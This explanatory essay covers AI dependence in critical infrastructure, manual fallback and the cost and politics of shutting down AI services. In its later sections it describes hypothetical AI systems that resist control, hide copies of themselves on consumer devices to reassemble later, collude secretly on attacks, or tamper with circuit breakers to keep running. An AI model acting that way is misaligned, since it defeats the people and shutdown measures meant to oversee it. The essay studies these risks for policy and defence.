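In most of these cases AI gives advice, and a person or ordinary automation acts on it. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI program that reads equipment outage reports for its engineers. Other systems control equipment directly, such as the AI that has controlled the cooling in some of Google's data centers since 2018. Operators can switch the AI off, and the cooling then returns to ordinary automatic rules.

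The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." They also want companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. But manufacturers already sell control devices with AI built in, and some may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a device can run without one, and to insist on being able to turn the AI off themselves.

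They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. Their suggested remedies include teaching staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and making sure that every process can return to traditional automation or manual control. Returning to traditional automation is cheaper than manual control because it needs few extra people, but the company must maintain two systems, including an old one that it hardly uses.

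AI also makes it harder to learn how a plant behaves. Engineers could look up the rules they wrote for older controllers, but even an expert may be unable to explain why a machine-learning model made a particular recommendation. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

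### Attacks that run themselves

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI to attack organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes programs that work much faster than a human intruder, quickly alter requests that fail, and use any passwords they discover. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI under an executive order, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).) Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure organizations (Skinner, 2026).

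The FBI describes attacks that steal data and does not report any in which AI opened breakers or stopped pumps. But stolen data can help with sabotage. CISA and its partners consider network diagrams and equipment lists especially valuable to attackers because they stay useful for a long time.

Hand-operated equipment is more valuable in these conditions because nobody can operate it over a network. An AI program could try passwords at a thousand water companies at once, but it can't turn a handwheel at any of them without a person or a robot on site. Working by hand is slow for the company's own staff too, but they only have to manage one company's equipment.

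The FBI also recommends that organizations cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers automatically, since people may react too slowly. At a water company, a security program might then disconnect a control room at night, and somebody would have to run the pumps by hand until engineers had checked the computers. Companies may need people with this skill more often as their defenses cut connections faster.

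### Official advice

In May 2025, CISA, the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department urged infrastructure companies to practice operating their equipment manually. Their guidance, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), also recommends routine tests of backups, standby systems and recovery plans, but doesn't specify how often to hold them or how many staff a company should keep.

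A year later, CISA asked for more through an initiative called CI Fortify. Companies should be ready to run for weeks or months while cut off from other networks, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. They should assume that phones, internet and suppliers may fail, and that attackers may already have some access to the control systems. They should also decide which customers are critical and how much service those customers need.

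In this plan, a company first disconnects its control systems from outside networks and lets the local automation carry on. As the American Hospital Association (2026) summarizes it, staff should practice replacing systems or switching to manual ones in case isolation fails. This order makes sense because an isolated plant that still runs automatically needs far fewer people than one run by hand. The plan works less well where equipment depends on an outside service, since a controller that gets its AI from the cloud or has to confirm its software license online could stop working when staff disconnect it.

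In July 2026, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners published detailed advice on isolating vital systems (announced in CISA, 2026). In *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, the Australian agency named advanced AI as one of the developments that make attackers more capable.

None of this is compulsory. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects CI Fortify to have some force anyway, because regulators, insurers or courts may ask after an incident whether a company followed it (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). That gives little incentive to a company that doesn't expect an incident.

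### Simulators and drills

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Some operators seem to want this. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual. Practice on the real plant makes it somewhat less efficient and may be too dangerous in a nuclear plant or on a congested grid.

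Simulators avoid that danger. According to Bainbridge, a crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a plant, while teaching quick and accurate reactions takes an expensive replica. But simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should also teach general problem-solving. In the test of Boeing 747 pilots, those who said they practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that their training covered only a few familiar failures.

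A drill on the real equipment can also reveal problems that a simulator can't, such as a valve that has rusted shut, a missing key to a pumping station, or crew radios that don't work there. The drill carries some risk of causing the outage it is meant to prepare for. The most extreme precedent is the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl reactor, which happened during a test of a backup power arrangement.

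Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Companies are likely to spend less on training these operators, since managers see little reason to pay for drills on a system that rarely fails.

### Manual controls and staffing rules

Training is no use if the equipment has no manual controls. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the most important gauges directly to the plant, so that operators could still read them if the computer failed, and to show the details on computer screens. This requires a second set of instruments that somebody has to test and repair. Including them in a new plant costs much less than adding them later.

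In *The Law of Stop*, Perez proposes a legal duty to fit any equipment that an AI agent operates with a clearly marked manual control. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. That would help with a robot or an oven, but a water company also needs controls that keep the pumps running.

Lawmakers can also set a minimum number of staff. A US plant with one running nuclear reactor must normally have at least four licensed operators on each shift. Pressure to relax such rules grows as automation improves. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator accepted a plan by the reactor developer NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. Using fewer operators is reasonable if the reactors shut down and cool themselves safely, as NuScale's design is meant to. A staffing minimum ensures that people are present, but they will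 lose their skills in the way Bainbridge described if they only watch screens.

Perez's other proposal would require hospitals, banks and utilities to provide a minimum service when AI is interrupted, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain the water supply. Rules for each sector would set the level. Perez found no such requirement in existing laws on business continuity or AI. The authority that can order an AI system to stop would also need its own plan, so that it doesn't depend on the system it is stopping.

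Providing only a minimum service makes manual operation much easier to staff. If 10 of the water company's 40 stations could supply enough water for drinking and firefighting, 20 people on 12-hour shifts could run them, so the company's 30 technicians would be enough.

### Is it worth the money?

There is a good economic case against keeping large crews for manual work. Companies install automation because it usually does the job better. It reacts to faults in a fraction of a second and spares workers from driving to a substation in a storm. Money spent on idle staff can't go toward replacing old pipes, which would prevent ordinary failures every year.

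The answer depends on the remedy, as a rough calculation for the water company with invented prices shows. If the company has 500,000 customers and going without water costs each of them $50 a day, a week's outage would cost them $175 million in total.

| Remedy | Cost per year | Pays off if it prevents one such week every |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent crews at all 40 stations (168 people at $100,000) | $16.8 million | 10 years |
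| One two-day drill at all 40 stations (1,920 hours at $60) | $115,000 | 1,500 years |

Permanent crews would cost each customer about $34 a year, which is hard to justify unless long failures become common. The drill would cost 23 cents. It might not work, and the company would have to borrow people for it. But even with only a one in ten chance of preventing the outage, it would pay off if such a failure threatened once in 150 years.

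A company may still not hold the drill, because its customers would bear most of the $175 million. That is an argument for legally requiring the drill, or for regulators letting companies add its cost to water bills.

The calculation also assumes that companies fail separately, so neighboring companies could lend their crews. If an attack hit many companies at once, or a government switched off an AI service that most of them used, they would all need their own crews at the same time.

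## Would anyone pull the switch in a society that depends on AI?

Officials would probably stop a single AI model or data center on fairly weak evidence, because stopping one by mistake would do little harm. They would wait much longer before cutting off AI services that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on, possibly until a shutdown could no longer work. As people come to depend more on AI, a shutdown would do more harm, so officials would need stronger evidence to order one.

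### How much evidence a shutdown needs

A simple rule from decision theory compares the two sides. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *q* the chance that a shutdown would work, *H* the harm it would avert and *C* its cost. Society pays *C* whether or not the threat is real. It avoids *H* only if the threat is real and the shutdown works, so on average a shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

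Suppose an AI system threatens to do $1 trillion of damage (*H*), and a shutdown has an even chance of stopping it (*q*). Then *q* × *H* is $500 billion, and dividing the cost of the shutdown by that figure gives how sure officials must be that the threat is real before a shutdown is justified.

| Cost of the shutdown | How likely the threat must be |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | More than 1% |
| $100 billion | More than 20% |
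| $500 billion | More than 100%, so no evidence is enough |

A larger threat would justify a shutdown at a lower probability. If the system could do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, a 1 percent chance that the threat was real would be enough to justify a $500 billion shutdown. Two officials who agree on the evidence could therefore disagree about the shutdown because they have different estimates of the worst case.

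Waiting for better evidence can weaken the case for acting. Suppose officials think a threat is 10 percent likely and a shutdown would work half the time. A week later they think the threat is 20 percent likely, but the system has spread and a shutdown would now work only one time in five. The chance that a shutdown averts the harm has fallen from 5 percent to 4 percent, even though officials now think the threat is twice as likely.

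The rule leaves out several things that matter to people. Deaths are hard to express in dollars. US transport regulators value preventing one at roughly $13 million, but many people would reject a calculation that weighed the deaths of hospital patients against bank losses. Officials can also expect to be blamed for deaths caused by a shutdown and to get little credit for preventing a catastrophe.

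Losing control of an AI system may be permanent, while an interrupted service can be restored, which is a reason to shut the system down on less evidence than the rule requires. But a shutdown can also do permanent harm, so this argument is strongest for shutdowns that spare emergency services.

People may demand far more evidence than the rule requires. A reader commenting on *Can't we just unplug it?* predicted that pulling the plug would become "unthinkable" even if everyone agreed that the systems had a 1 percent chance of helping to cause human extinction. That seems plausible, because the losses from a shutdown are immediate and visible, while the harm it prevents is neither.

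### What recent outages cost

Nobody has shut down a society's AI services, but two accidental computer outages give a rough idea of the cost.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Amazon's cloud, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty update to security software | Failure of an internal system that looks up addresses |
| Duration | Hours to days | About 14.5 hours |
| Estimated loss | $5.4 billion, for the Fortune 500 without Microsoft | $500 million to $650 million, for US companies |
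| Services hit | Airlines, hospitals, banks | Payments, ride-hailing, restaurant orders, ChatGPT |

Both loss estimates come from Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages and so has some interest in making them seem expensive. Its CrowdStrike figure also leaves out every company below the Fortune 500.

Losses in the CrowdStrike outage varied widely by industry. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that health care companies lost $1.9 billion and banks $1.1 billion. Six airlines together lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million. A shutdown that spared a few industries would cost much less than one that hit all of them equally.

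The hospital disruption is better documented. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most of the hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days. The scans couldn't show whether any patients were harmed or whether staff found a way around the problem.

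Repairs were slow because someone had to go to each crashed computer and fix it by hand. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff went back to paper records, Healthcare Brew reported. At ten minutes each, the repairs would take 7,500 hours of work. Officials planning a shutdown would have to account for the time needed to restart everything.

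Amazon's outage cost less partly because the worst of it, about two and a half hours, came at night in the United States, according to Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025). People planning a shutdown could choose a similar hour, if the danger allowed it. But the outage spread far beyond northern Virginia, where it began, because many of Amazon's services elsewhere depend on its cluster of well over 100 data centers there. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Riddle and O'Brien (2025), in *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’*, called this a fragility for modern society. The outage disrupted about 70,000 organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025).

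SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that the services that went down included AI products such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. A government that cut the power to a cloud region to stop an AI system would also cut off payment apps and restaurants.

Neither outage lasted as long as a shutdown might. If a shutdown cost $5 billion a day, the total would reach $100 billion after 20 days and $500 billion after 100. The actual total would probably rise faster, as inventories ran out and companies went bankrupt. Cutting power to whole regions would cost even more. If losses grew in proportion to the size of the economy, a day like the Iberian blackout would cost the United States around $30 billion.

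Customers would bear most of the losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10 to 20 percent of the CrowdStrike losses. Most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours, so many companies hit by the Amazon outage could expect no compensation. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) adds that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better contracts. Companies that expect to pay for a shutdown themselves have good reason to lobby against it.

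### How far hospitals, banks and governments rely on AI

Surveys show that most large institutions in the US and Britain now use AI, but these surveys don't measure what would happen if the AI stopped.

In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient records, up from 66 percent a year earlier, according to the US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025). These programs estimate things like a patient's risk of falling ill again. In a survey of 120 US health systems, 75 percent used at least one AI application, up from 59 percent in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*).

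British financial firms have adopted AI just as fast. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) put the share using AI at 75 percent, up from 58 percent in 2022. By 2026 it was 86 percent, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that outside companies supply 53 percent of the AI systems that the firms consider most important. Three suppliers account for 79 percent of the firms' cloud and computing relationships, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, which about 100 firms completed.

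Governments use AI widely too. US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before, though many were for internal office work.

A doctor who loses access to records may not know what drugs a patient takes, but can still examine the patient if only an AI risk score is missing. Removing only the AI from most hospitals and banks today would probably do less damage than the CrowdStrike outage did. That will change as companies cut the staff who used to do the work and connect AI to systems that act without human approval.

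### Why people doubt a ruinous threat

A government might hope that AI companies, or even AI systems, would behave better if they knew it could shut them down. Deterrence theory, developed for nuclear weapons, explains why this may not work. A threat deters only if the other side expects its maker to carry it out, and people doubt threats that would ruin the maker. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

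Suppose a national shutdown of AI services would cost $300 billion, with the other numbers as before. Even if officials thought there was a 50 percent chance that the danger was real, a shutdown would avert only $250 billion of harm on average, so they would not order one. A company that could estimate these numbers would know that, and a capable AI system could too. If the government prepared well enough to halve the cost, the threat of a shutdown would become believable, because officials would then order one whenever they thought the danger was more than 30 percent likely to be real.

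A threat against a single company is easier to believe, particularly since the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Customers could switch to other models then, but not if every large model went offline at once.

Deterrence also assumes that an AI system plans ahead and has something to lose. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

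### What delays a decision

False alarms make it hard to act on any particular warning. Suppose a real emergency happens once every ten years, and a warning system catches nine out of ten emergencies but also raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. Over ten years it would produce about 36 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so any given alarm has about a 2.4 percent chance of being real. With the same $1 trillion threat, that justifies a shutdown costing up to $12 billion. Officials could reasonably pause a model or a data center at each alarm, but not the country's banks.

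People also stop taking alarms seriously after enough false ones. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged agents is one answer, because doubt then leads to pausing the agent instead of delaying action. Such a rule works only while pauses cause little disruption.

Divided authority adds further delay. If five officials must all approve a shutdown, and each would independently approve it four times out of five, all five would agree only about one time in three. A single decision-maker would be faster but easier to corrupt or deceive. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, a shutdown power that is too concentrated becomes "a political or commercial weapon," and one that is too diffuse is useless when people need it most.

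Revenue gives the developer a reason to delay a shutdown. By the estimates used earlier for on-site power, a gigawatt of AI computing earns between $30 million and $270 million a day. The company would lose all of that during a pause, and customers might move to a rival. Most of the harm from a rogue system, however, would fall on other people. The developer's staff also usually have the best evidence of whether the threat is real, so officials would have to rely on a company that loses money if it is.

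### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, has tried to work out in advance which responses suit which emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) sorts the emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict. It also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately resists control, from accidental ones, in which people lose control because systems interact too fast or because everyone has come to depend on them.

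| Class | What people restrict | Response to an adversarial incident | Response to an accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Computing clusters, networks, robots | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national limits on computing |
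| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Shutdown despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

Class 0 tools are already on sale. Axios described a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the passwords and keys that the agent uses. A mistaken stop does less harm when it affects a smaller unit.

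For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people set up beforehand and can quickly reset. US stock exchanges use them to halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in two weeks in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Nobody had to prove that the market was in danger, because a 15-minute halt does little harm.

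Adversarial incidents need deliberate escalation, in which officials start with small measures and get approval at a higher level for each more severe step. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the system was no longer a threat. Circuit breakers are generally a bad fit for Class 2 because one false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for a great many people.

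Gruetzemacher suggests that officials take a step when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the step would cause. That works if they are sure that the threat is real and that a shutdown would stop it. If each has only an even chance of being true, the decision rule requires the threatened harm to be more than four times the harm the shutdown would cause.

Ending a shutdown could be as hard as starting it. If people restored the networks before removing the AI system, they would face the same problem again. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on consumers' devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the system once people relax. Officials worried about this could keep networks off for weeks, and the harm would grow every day.

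The framework leaves out how to detect an incident and identify its type. This is a serious gap because circuit breakers and escalation call for opposite handling. If officials mistook a hostile system for an accident, they would reset the breakers and let the system continue. Gruetzemacher also leaves out international coordination, and one country alone could not contain a system running in several.

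### Making a shutdown affordable

Governments can make a shutdown cheaper by preparing for it, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience to containment measures. The first priority is to keep food, medicine and power available. If preparation cut the cost of a shutdown from $100 billion to $50 billion, the probability of danger needed to justify one in the earlier example would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent, and officials might be able to act days sooner.

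A second kind of resilience would preserve people's ability to shut things down. Gruetzemacher's examples are power plants with a physical off-switch that no hacker can bypass and that only two people on site, acting together, can reverse, and robots that stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission.

Gruetzemacher considers these measures politically easier than slowing down AI development, which is probably true, since no business depends on a fragile food supply. They may still not happen. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher knows of no state that has acted on their work.

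Another proposal, called safe fallback, would have customers switch to weaker, more trusted AI models during an emergency. Suppose a company uses an advanced model to watch its network for hackers, and the developer learns that copies of the model are secretly working together on an attack. The developer would immediately send the company's requests to an older model, with instructions that the developer and the company had tested beforehand, and the company would call in human experts. Regulators could require such a plan for critical services, as they require hospitals to have backup power.

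If the older model could do 80 percent of the work by value, a $100 billion shutdown would cost $20 billion, and the confidence in the danger needed to justify it would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. But a power cut at the main site would stop the older model too, unless the developer kept it on chips somewhere else. The older model may also be a poor defense against hackers who use a newer one, and people would have to be confident that the dangerous system had not tampered with it.

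The proposal is only a sketch, and someone would still have to decide what each service should fall back to. Some tasks might fall back to ordinary software or paper.

### The dangers of having a switch

A switch that can stop a country's AI services can also stop them at the wrong time. CrowdStrike's security software took down millions of computers, with no attacker involved, because one company could update them all at once.

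Even rare accidents can outweigh the benefit of a switch. Suppose a national switch goes off by accident once a century and costs $100 billion each time, an average of $1 billion a year. In a real emergency with the same numbers as before, using it would avert $500 billion of harm on average and cost $100 billion, a net gain of $400 billion. The switch is then worth having only if people need it more often than once every 400 years. Separate switches for each region or company would make accidents smaller, but operators would have to use more of them in a widespread emergency.

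Someone could also set off the switch to cause an outage. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if anyone tampers with them, so that a rogue system cannot keep itself running by breaking them. But an attacker would then only have to damage a breaker. Requiring two people in different places to approve a shutdown would make this harder but would also slow a real shutdown.

Governments could abuse the power as well. A president could threaten to switch off a company over an unrelated dispute, or cut off a service that critics of the government use. As a safeguard, shutdown orders could lapse after three days unless a judge extended them. Officials could then act first and justify the order later, though three days without service might be enough to punish a company.

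### Does dependence make people more careful?

People who rely on a technology also have reasons to keep it under control, as British financial firms seem to show. According to 凤凰网, 80 percent of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents trade in the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own. These firms could lose a lot of money in a few minutes, so they keep a person in charge.

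This caution has limits. In the same survey, only 24 percent of the firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems well, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. A firm can limit what an agent does with its money while knowing little about the model behind it.

A bank also takes precautions mainly to protect itself, so it has good reason to prevent bad trades but less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hit everyone.
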